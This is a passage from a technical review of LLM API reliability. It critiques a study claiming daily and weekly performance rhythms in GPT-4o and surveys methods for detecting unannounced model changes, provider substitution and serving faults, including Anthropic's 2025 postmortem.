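A Fourier analysis treats a series as a sum of waves with different frequencies and measures the strength of each. To look for a 24-hour rhythm, it multiplies each score's distance from the mean by the height of a 24-hour wave at that moment, then adds up the products. If the scores rise and fall in step with the wave, most products are positive and the sum is large. Otherwise, positive and negative products mostly cancel. A second wave, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, detects rhythms that peak at other times of day. Squaring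 the two sums and combining them gives the power at that frequency.

Random scores have some power at every frequency, so the analysis needs a significance threshold. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled their series 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm but keeps the same scores. They called a frequency significant if its power exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled series. To get steadier estimates, they cut the series into overlapping segments of about 22 days and averaged the power across segments. This also blurs neighboring frequencies together.

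They did not expect a simple 24-hour rhythm. Demand for AI services has a different daily pattern on weekdays than at weekends, so its effect on the model should also change over the week. In the simplest case, a weekly wave changes the strength of a daily one:

$$[a + b\cos(2\pi f_w t)]\cos(2\pi f_d t) = a\cos(2\pi f_d t) + \tfrac{b}{2}\cos(2\pi (f_d+f_w)t) + \tfrac{b}{2}\cos(2\pi (f_d-f_w)t)$$

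Here $f_d$ is one cycle per day, $f_w$ is one cycle per week, $a$ is the average strength of the daily rhythm, and $b$ is how much that strength changes over the week. The last two terms, called sidebands, are waves with 8/7 and 6/7 of a cycle per day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. A daily rhythm that changes over the week therefore produces peaks on both sides of 24 hours.

### Six peaks, but none at 24 hours

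The analysis found six significant frequencies. The last column shows the period that each of the researchers' explanations predicts, recalculated from the formula.

| Observed period | Power | Researchers' explanation | Predicted period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | Weekly rhythm | 7.0 days |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | Weekly rhythm, blurred | 7.0 days |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | Lower sideband of the daily rhythm | 28.0 hours |
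| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | Upper sideband of the daily rhythm | 21.0 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | Sideband of a 12-hour component | 11.2 or 12.9 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | Sideband of an 8-hour component | 8.4 hours |

The researchers calculated that the six waves together account for 20.3% of the variance of the series. The sum of the waves had a peak-to-peak range of 0.139, or about 14% of the scoring scale.

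Some of the paper's explanations fit poorly. It attributes the gap between 30.9 and 28.0 hours to blurring, but blurring is strongest at the nearest frequencies, so a 28-hour rhythm should have shown up more clearly at 27.6 and 29.2 hours. Those are the two closest periods the analysis could distinguish, and neither is on the list. The explanation for the 9.6-hour peak relies on an arithmetic error. The paper puts the sidebands of a 12-hour component at 9.2 and 10.6 hours, but one must be shorter than 12 hours and the other longer.

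The prediction is also very flexible. Its general form allows any whole number of daily cycles plus or minus any whole number of weekly cycles, so a peak could fall at every multiple of one cycle per week. Every frequency in the analysis is close to one of these multiples.

The missing peak at 24 hours is a bigger problem for the explanation based on server load. If the daily rhythm were present from Monday to Friday and absent at weekends, the 24-hour peak would have about eight times the power of each adjacent sideband. The peak can vanish while the sidebands remain only if $a$ is close to zero. The rhythm would then have to reverse during the week, so that the good hours on some days were the bad hours on others, whereas working hours are similar from one weekday to the next.

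### What random sampling predicts

Tschisgale and Wulff do not compare the total variation in their series with the variation expected from sampling alone. The calculations below, which are not from the paper, make that comparison using their published figures.

With $\sigma_s$ again standing for sampling variation and $\sigma_o$ for occasion variation, an average of ten answers from one occasion has the variance

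$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average of ten}) = \sigma_o^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{10}$$

| Quantity | Variance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of ten answers, observed | 0.00687 | Published standard deviation of 0.0829, squared |
| Averages of ten answers, if the model never changed | 0.00676 | Calculated: 0.260² / 10 |
| Real change between occasions ($\sigma_o^2$) | 0.00012 | Calculated from the two figures above |
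| Change that the paper assigns to the six rhythms | 0.00139 | Published |

Real change between occasions therefore makes up about 2% of the variance, a standard deviation of 0.011. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 2.4%. If the researchers replaced missing answers with average values, the series would look slightly steadier than it was, and the true share could be about 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

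The paper attributes 20% of the variance in the averages to the six rhythms and the other 80% to sampling noise. But sampling noise should account for about 98%, so the share attributed to the rhythms is about eleven times what is left. If all six rhythms were real, the averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.090 instead of 0.083.

Chance could also explain the number of peaks. The analysis tested 87 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, so about four should pass even if the scores are pure noise. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in 27% of pure-noise series. The strongest of the six peaks, at 21.0 hours, has roughly 2.3 times the average power of noise, and about half of all pure-noise series would contain a peak at least that strong. Comparing the highest peak in the real series with the highest peak in each shuffled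 series would have accounted for the number of tests.

Noise can explain 20% of the variance because the researchers added up only the frequencies that had already passed the threshold. With their settings, a frequency needs about 3% of the variance to pass, so any six that pass will account for at least 18%. The smoothing applied to each segment also makes some power count at several neighboring frequencies, so for pure noise the 87 powers would sum to about 150% of the variance. The peak-to-peak figure of 0.139 has the same weakness, since it comes from adding up the same six selected waves.

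GPT-4o may still have varied over time. With 702 data points, the variance of the series has a standard error of about 5%, three times the amount left over for real change. The results are compatible with no change at all, but also with a standard deviation between occasions of up to about 0.03. A regular cycle of one or two points could therefore have gone undetected.

The data and code are public on the Open Science Framework (OSF), so anyone can run a more direct test, such as calculating the 56 weekday-and-hour averages separately for the first and second halves of the period. The correlation between the two sets of averages should be about 0.56 if the variation that the paper calls periodic repeated every week, and near zero if it is noise. This test doesn't depend on the shape of the rhythm or on choosing among frequencies. Another version of the preprint, *Evidence for Daily and Weekly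 Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, reports the same 20%. Its page on Sciety, a site that collects reviews of preprints, showed no reviews or comments in April 2026.

### Why an effect of load remains plausible

The hypothesis is reasonable because chatbot use peaks during working hours on weekdays, and providers have to keep response times acceptable when demand is high. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers could save computation, possibly at the expense of quality, by shortening the prompt, sending requests to a version of the model with lower numerical precision, or choosing tokens from a smaller vocabulary. These techniques exist, but the paper has no evidence that OpenAI used any of them for GPT-4o. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. Ordinary batching could also make quality vary with load, though the laboratory tests found that its rounding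 effects did not consistently lower accuracy.

The researchers call their own explanation for the best and worst hours "simplistic and speculative". They point out that an old snapshot may run on its own servers, away from the traffic for newer models, and that users in different time zones smooth out the peaks in demand.

They also acknowledge that they tested one type of task on one model, with only ten answers at a time and three hours between measurements. They did not test a locally hosted model for comparison, and they consider doing so a crucial next step. If server load causes the pattern, a model on a private machine with no other users should not show it.

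They recommend spreading measurements over at least a full week, with ten or more answers every hour, which comes to at least 1,680 answers for a single task. This averages over any daily or weekly pattern, so the advice is sound even if the patterns they reported aren't real. The schedule is less useful for finding a pattern. With answers as variable as GPT-4o's, 1,680 are enough to reliably detect a difference between busy and quiet hours only if it is about 3.6 points or more.

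### Time-stamped accuracy data from 2026

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a replication as a check in the appendix of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compares the scores of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models through their APIs and through their chat websites. They recorded the time of 50,173 calls to seven systems between March and May 2026. For each system, they tested whether the hour or the weekday helped predict which answers were correct, after accounting for the question, the benchmark and the means of access.

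Hour of the day and weekday explained almost none of the variance in the results. Adding hour to the statistical model raised the share of variance explained by at most 0.11 percentage points, and adding weekday raised it by at most 0.04. The possible effects are larger than these figures suggest. For an LLM with 90% accuracy, 0.11% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about one percentage point between hours. But GPT-5.3 Instant, the system with the 0.11% figure, had only about 284 calls per hour of the day, and chance alone could produce a spread of that size.

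Wang and colleagues' results cover many questions and three providers, which makes them better evidence in that respect than the GPT-4o series, but they don't directly contradict Tschisgale and Wulff. Wang and colleagues tested hours and weekdays separately, so they would have missed a daily rhythm that reversed during the week and canceled out on average. They also ran most combinations of model and benchmark within a few days, which leaves little information about weekdays. Several of the benchmarks were easy for current models, and small changes are hard to detect when a model almost always passes.

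*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of 16 models with about 100 short tests, most of them run daily at 2 a.m. Eastern time. Between August 17 and 31, 2026, every model's score fluctuated, and some models changed places in the ranking. The researchers suggest that models may improve and get worse after release.

Each model had only one attempt per test, though. If a model passes 70% of 100 tests on average, chance alone could give its daily score a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points. The two DeepSeek models, which fluctuated most, took only the 35 tests without images, so chance would affect their scores more. The project ran the tests at the same hour each day, so it can't detect a daily rhythm, and its two weeks included each weekday only two or three times. Repeating every test several times a day would help separate real changes from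 noise.

### Rhythms in thinking and speed

A load effect might show up in the length of a model's reasoning before it shows up in accuracy. In April 2026, a programmer who goes by benvanik published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis of his own Claude Code logs, with text that Claude wrote. He estimated the length of the model's hidden reasoning from the length of an encrypted signature attached to it. Where both the reasoning and the signature were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97.

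Users had complained that Claude was worst during US business hours. Before March 8, the estimated reasoning was about 10% longer outside working hours, but from March 8 to April 1 it was 18% shorter outside them. The analysis still concludes that the amount of thinking had begun to depend on server load, because it varied more by hour. The longest hourly median was 2.6 times the shortest before March 8 and 8.8 times afterward.

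That growth comes from two hours with little data. The 1 a.m. figure is based on 13 blocks of reasoning and the 6 a.m. figure on 50, while most other hours have more than 400. Without those two hours, the ratio after March 8 is 2.6, the same as before. The logs also come from one person, who may have given the model different work in the evening than in the morning.

Other changes complicate the comparison between the two periods. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4, which could have shortened the reasoning at every hour. Claude Code team member bcherny replied on Hacker News that hiding the reasoning from users, which benvanik had linked to the decline, did not affect how much the model thought.

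Reports of a daily pattern in speed are clearer. In *The Gemini API is unreliable in the morning (PST)*, a post on Google's forum, a developer writes that the response times of two Gemini models more than triple at around 9 a.m. Pacific time every day and stay high for several hours. This is one customer's account, without published measurements, but a slowdown of that size would be enough to affect many evaluations with a time limit.

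In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the share of valid reasoning answers that arrived before the deadline fell from about 79% to 1.4% when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56. The drop was due to lateness, since almost none of the answers were invalid. The GPT-4o series could not have shown an effect like this because it measured only the quality of the answers.

### An experiment that could settle the question

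A decisive test would need many tasks, hourly measurements, several providers and a local control. It should use tasks that the models pass between about 20% and 80% of the time, so that small changes in performance are easier to detect. Each task should appear equally often at every hour of the week. If four groups of tasks ran in a fixed rotation, each group would run at the same hours every day, and differences in difficulty between the groups would look like a daily pattern.

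At least one of the models should have open weights, so that the evaluator could send the same tasks at the same moments to a provider's copy and to one on a private machine under constant load. The other models should be fixed snapshots from different providers. The harness should record the response time, token count and any retry for every call. It should let every run finish, then calculate the score with and without a time limit. Regrading all the answers together at the end, in random order, would rule out changes in the grader as a cause of score differences.

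The evaluator should decide before starting which hours count as busy, then compare the busy hours with the quiet ones, which replaces 87 tests with one. Suppose that half of the hours are busy and that a single run has a variance of 0.2, which is typical of such tasks. Detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability then takes about 63,000 runs per model, or 47 an hour for eight weeks. A two-point difference takes a quarter as many. The evaluator should calculate the margin of error from how much the difference varies from day to day, so that it includes occasion variation.

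With eight weeks of measurements, the evaluator could also look for more complicated patterns. They could calculate an average for each of the 168 hours of the week from the odd-numbered weeks, then check whether the same pattern appears in the even-numbered weeks.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The provider's copy gets worse at busy hours, but the private copy doesn't | The provider's servers or settings |
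| Both copies get worse at the same hours | The evaluator's own code, tools or grader |
| Only the score with a time limit falls | Slower responses |
| The score falls and the model also writes fewer reasoning tokens | Less thinking under load |
| No difference, and the same hours don't stand out again in later weeks | Any effect on these models is probably smaller than a point |

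## Outside monitoring of hosted models for unannounced changes

Any effect of server load would come and go with traffic, but a provider can also change a hosted model permanently. Researchers first looked for these changes by giving two versions of a model the same test. They now use cheap statistical probes that can run every hour.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

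All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that GPT-4's usual guess had changed but that it had not lost an ability, because neither version could really test for primes.

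Chen and colleagues then revised the paper to use 500 primes and 500 composites.

| Model and prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for yes or no | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for yes or no | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. Its average answer fell from 638 characters to four because it no longer wrote out any reasoning.

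The 84% in March may not reflect real ability, because many of the composites were easy. If the March version still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. About two thirds of the composites in the researchers' range end in 5 or an even digit, so the model could have come close to that score using the last digit alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30, which made such shortcuts impossible.

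The results on a second task in the revised paper are harder to explain as a change of guess. The models had to count the "happy numbers" in a short range, which takes repeated arithmetic on each number's digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 points in June, when it mostly did not follow the instruction. A different prompt might have restored the earlier accuracy, but an evaluation with a fixed prompt would have recorded a large drop.

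Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in a model's behavior can break a product even if the model keeps the same ability. The June version of GPT-4, for example, added text around the code it wrote. Chen and colleagues counted such answers as failures because a computer could not run them directly, and did not check whether the code itself was correct. A pipeline that passes the whole answer to the next step would fail because of the extra text, even though a human reader would hardly notice it.

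The study shows how much a score can change if an alias starts pointing to a newer snapshot. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed a model it had promised to keep fixed, because the two snapshots had different names.

### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

Repeating a benchmark is an expensive way to look for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method needs only one token per request:

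1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates.
2. Collect one group of responses from before a given moment and another from after it.
3. Average each token's log probability within each group, then calculate how far apart the averages are.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and repeat the calculation. If the shuffled groups are rarely as far apart as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

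For $k$ tokens with average log probabilities $\bar a_i$ before and $\bar b_i$ after, the distance in step 3 is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

Averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate between requests, depending on the batch and the GPU. The shuffling in step 4, called a permutation test, shows how large $S$ would be if those fluctuations were the only cause of differences.

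To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers altered each of five open-weight models in 58 ways, for example by training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. They report the AUC, which is the probability that $S$ is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. The tracking method could detect a single step of additional training on one conversation.

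At GPT-4.1 prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions on the same schedule. But a complete test takes many requests. In live monitoring, the researchers compared 24 hourly responses with the next 24, so a change could take about a day to show up clearly.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (a particular model served by a particular provider) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. They had no independent record of real changes, so they set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms. When asked about the suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

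The monitoring found no suspected changes on OpenAI's own API, though its 19 endpoints would have had about seven at the other providers' average rate. One of these endpoints was `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff tested from August to October 2025. The monitoring covered that whole period, so a lasting change to the model is unlikely. It could not detect a daily rhythm, however, because each group of 24 responses covered a full day and any such rhythm would have averaged out.

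The method works only where an API returns log probabilities, so it can't monitor GPT-6 Astra, for example. In 2025, 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. The laboratory tests found that rounding differences flip a token only in such near-ties, and small changes to a model have the same effect.

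The formula for sampling shows why. If the scores of the top two tokens differ by $\delta$ and other tokens are negligible, the first token has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose an update moves $\delta$ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an evaluator would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, $p$ rises from 50% to 73%, and fewer than 100 samples before and after the update would reveal the change. If $\delta$ had started at 1, the model would almost always choose the same token at the low temperature, before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity grows without limit for tied tokens and disappears for all others.

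To find border inputs, they send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different first tokens. Rounding creates many exact ties between top tokens, which should otherwise be almost impossible, and changes in batching can alter which token is selected from one request to the next. A batch-invariant server would probably have no border inputs, but a single changed token on such a server would be strong evidence of a change.

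The researchers sample each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference, and later draw three new samples of each. They compare the two sets using the total variation distance, where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the shares of token $t$ in the old and new samples:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |p_t - q_t|$$

If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now produces the same one three times, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would do this by chance a quarter of the time on one prompt, but only about once in 1,000 checks on all five.

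A complete check every hour costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $67 for the best earlier method that used only text. In tests on altered models, the check had an AUC of 0.90 and the earlier method had an AUC of 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One of these appears in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An evaluator who missed the announcement would have kept reporting the new model's results under the old name.

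The researchers counted a change only if the distance stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four days, so they would have missed a fault that lasted only a weekend. The method also works best at temperature zero, which many current models no longer accept, and it can fail if the provider hides the model's reasoning. Many endpoints also behave differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, and Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that he isn't sure why.

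### Comparing whole sets of answers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which works without log probabilities and sends the same prompts to every endpoint. Each check uses 800 short requests. Stability Monitor converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.

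For each prompt, the system calculates the energy distance between the old answers $X$ and the new answers $Y$:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one. The other two terms, which are subtracted, are the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. If nothing has changed, an old and a new answer are on average about as far apart as two answers from the same set, so $E$ is near zero. The system sums $E$ over all prompts and uses a permutation test to judge whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

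A monitor that runs every few hours with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time would raise one within days. Stability Monitor therefore combines evidence across checks, using a method designed for repeated testing, and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves. It detected a different model, a newer version, different serving software and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

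In November 2025, the system monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several providers. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was stable throughout, but almost every check at DeepInfra indicated a change. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours, but a mix of servers with different hardware or software could produce the same result. In December, the system detected a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

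| Method | What it compares | Requests and cost | Result for a small change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Average log probabilities of one token | One request an hour, $0.14 a year | Detects one step of extra training | An API that returns log probabilities |
| Border inputs | First tokens on five near-tied prompts | 15 requests an hour, $2.20 a year | AUC of 0.87 for one step of extra training | A temperature at or near zero |
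| Stability Monitor | Embeddings of short answers | 800 requests per check | 18 checks to detect a temperature change of 0.1 | Text output only |

### Checking whether a provider serves the model it names

All three methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they would miss a provider that had served a cheaper model than advertised from the start. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested methods for detecting such substitution and found ways for a provider to defeat most of them.

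A provider could save money by serving a quantized model, whose weights take up fewer bits. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had been about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models. Asking a model to identify itself didn't help either, because the answers often gave the right family name but almost never the right size or precision.

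A provider could also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that a statistical test comparing a provider's answers with those of a genuine copy could not reliably detect a substitute that produced 20% of the answers. At that rate, 74% of runs of a six-call pipeline would include at least one answer from the substitute. A dishonest provider could recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

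Log probabilities carry more information than text, but they also differ between types of GPU and serving software. An auditor who compares a provider's log probabilities with those of a private copy of the model can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the model or the serving setup. For this reason, the conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". The results of log probability tracking are compatible with this conclusion because tracking compares an endpoint only with itself and counts a change in the serving setup as a change.

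Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can prove cryptographically which software and model they are running. These environments slow inference only modestly, but the provider has to install them.

### Commercial gateways

An evaluator may reach a model through a gateway, a company that resells access to many providers' models through one API. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten gateways with a tool called GateScope. They asked each model 55 questions five times and trained classifiers to recognize models by features of their answers, such as correctness, length and structure.

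On OpenAI's own API, the classifier identified 97% of GPT-5's answers as GPT-5's. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. For GPT-4o, the share was 98% on the official API and between 47% and 95% on the gateways.

The lowest figures make substitution likely but do not measure how often it happened, because a gateway that served the right model but added its own instructions or cut answers short would also score lower. Such interference would matter to an evaluator too. Near the end of a 25-turn conversation, GPT-4o recalled an updated preference and an assigned identity in all five trials on the official API. On one gateway, the same check passed in only one of five trials, perhaps because the gateway had dropped part of the conversation or switched models.

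The paper's response times follow a pattern that independent measurements would not produce. For mathematics questions, the slowest GPT-4o answer took between 45.5 and 45.8 times as long as the fastest on the official API and on every gateway, even though the times themselves differed between services by a factor of up to 4.5. The ratios for the other three types of question are also nearly constant. Someone should repeat the study before anyone relies on its exact figures.

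### Linking a safety evaluation to the model served

A customer may not be able to tell whether the model behind an API is the one in the provider's published safety evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviews the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. To connect an evaluation to a served model, a customer would need to know which version the provider evaluated, which version the API is serving, and which changes lead to a new evaluation. No provider's documents fully met this standard.

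*Silent Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for nine companies that serve their own models. Anthropic came closest on one point because it names the fixed snapshot it evaluated, but an outsider can't verify that the API returns that snapshot.

These reviews show that no one can tell from the public documents whether a provider serves the same model it evaluated. Despite the first paper's title, they don't show that any provider serves a different one. Evaluators have the same problem with their own results, since a model name doesn't identify the serving stack.

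### Tracking a task score every day

The company MarginLab measures performance directly by running about 50 software problems a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In January 2026, it reported that the pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54% over a month.

A single day's result says little about a change of that size. At a pass rate of 56%, the 95% margin for 50 runs is

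$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50}} = 0.138$$

or about 14 points. For 1,500 runs, roughly a month's worth, it is 2.5 points. By that standard a four-point fall is significant, but only if the 58% is exact. If the 58% also came from 1,500 runs, the margin for the difference is 3.6 points, and the fall only just exceeds it. If it came from a single week, the margin is almost six points. Reliably detecting a four-point fall would take about 2,400 runs before the change and 2,400 after it, or 48 days of testing on each side.

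These margins may be too wide or too narrow. If the tracker repeats the same 50 problems every day, the daily results should vary less than the formula predicts, because some problems almost always pass and others almost always fail. In the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one combination's scores varied about half as much as the formula predicts. But the formula also leaves out occasion variation, and including it would widen the margins.

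Even a clear fall in the pass rate could come from a change in the harness rather than the model. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code. That release includes the harness, which Anthropic tunes for each new model, partly by changing the system prompt. To separate the two effects, MarginLab would have to run an older release alongside the newest one.

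A member of the Claude Code team wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the client on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. But a two-day fault would have had to lower the pass rate by about 60 points on both days to reduce a 30-day average by four. The fault can't explain the whole decline, which may have been partly or entirely chance.

Daily testing on this scale is also expensive. MarginLab's operator estimated that the runs would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. The money for one day of runs would pay for more than 40 years of hourly checks with border inputs at GPT-4.1 prices.

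### From an alarm to an effect on the score

The cheap detectors show that an endpoint changed, but they don't measure how much its performance on an evaluated task dropped. Leshin and colleagues and both of Chauvin's teams did not measure task scores before and after the changes they found on live endpoints. Some of those changes were probably harmless. On one endpoint, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

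A larger statistic does not necessarily mean a larger effect on a task. The distance $S$ describes the first token after the prompt "x", and border inputs are sensitive because their two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. In the laboratory tests by Xin and colleagues, heavier load changed the text of most of Qwen's answers but hardly affected its accuracy.

A score can also fall without triggering an alarm. If a provider's servers slow down, more runs will exceed their time limits even though every token stays the same. A provider could also make the model more likely to stop early, which would shorten answers but leave the first token unchanged.

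To measure the effect on a task, an evaluator has to compare runs of that task from before and after the change. An alarm gives an approximate date for the change, so the evaluator can make one comparison instead of checking every possible date for a drop. But the earlier runs must already exist, because the provider may no longer offer the old version.

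## What providers' own incident reports show

An outside detector can show when a hosted model changed, but not why. The provider has the deployment records and can undo a change to see whether the problem disappears. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of periods when users complained that a model had become worse. They traced the confirmed problems to routing, sampling code and product settings, and none to new model weights.

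### Anthropic, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating late in the month, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped. Two of them occurred on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips.

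| Fault | Models | Period | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent short requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix on September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| A compiler fault disturbed the choice of tokens on TPU servers | Haiku 3.5; probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | From August 25–26; rolled back on September 4 (Haiku) and 12 (Opus) | Not published |

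The routing fault began while Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens. Some short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which divides traffic among servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share.

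The fault was much rarer on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which also sell access to Claude. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted on Bedrock, and fewer than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Running the same tasks through Vertex AI and Anthropic's own API could therefore have shown that the problem was caused by how the model was served rather than by the model itself.

The corrupted output was easier to recognize. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier Anthropic notice about faults, probably the same ones, that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A short weekly evaluation would have had about a one-in-three chance of running during those hours.

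Evaluators who want to discard affected results need to be careful with the dates. A September 9 status notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the routing fault as ending on September 4. But according to the postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16, or Bedrock until September 18.

### Why sticky routing makes runs fail together

About 30% of Claude Code users during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault can affect that many people even if it misroutes only a small share of requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, if the router handles each request independently.

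But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server would probably answer the follow-ups. Providers often have good reason to do this, because a server that has already processed a conversation can reuse some of the work, but it also means that a fault on one server affects a whole conversation.

If the router had placed each call independently during the worst hour, 65% of runs of a six-call pipeline would have had at least one call on a wrong server, but almost none would have had all six on one. With perfectly sticky routing, all six calls would have gone to a wrong server in 16% of runs, and none would have in the other 84%. A retry would not have helped much, since it would probably have gone back to the same server.

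The effect on a whole evaluation depends on whether the router assigns servers by conversation or by customer, which Anthropic does not specify. Suppose 500 tasks have a pass rate of 70% on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If the router places each run independently, the expected score is 68.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. If it keeps all of a customer's traffic on one server, the expected score is 70% for 84% of evaluators and 60% for the other 16%. In that case, routing alone produces a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and adding runs in the same hour doesn't reduce it.

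All of one evaluator's runs would share this error, but a colleague who tested the same model in the same hour might see nothing wrong. Similarly, some of Anthropic's users reported bad answers while others saw normal performance, and the contradictory reports made the cause harder to find.

### How a compiler fault removed the best token

The third fault involved the code that draws each of Claude's tokens. This code normally keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%, and draws from those. Finding them takes time because the model is spread across many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate search. The search could be wrong about the least likely tokens, but such errors would hardly affect the text.

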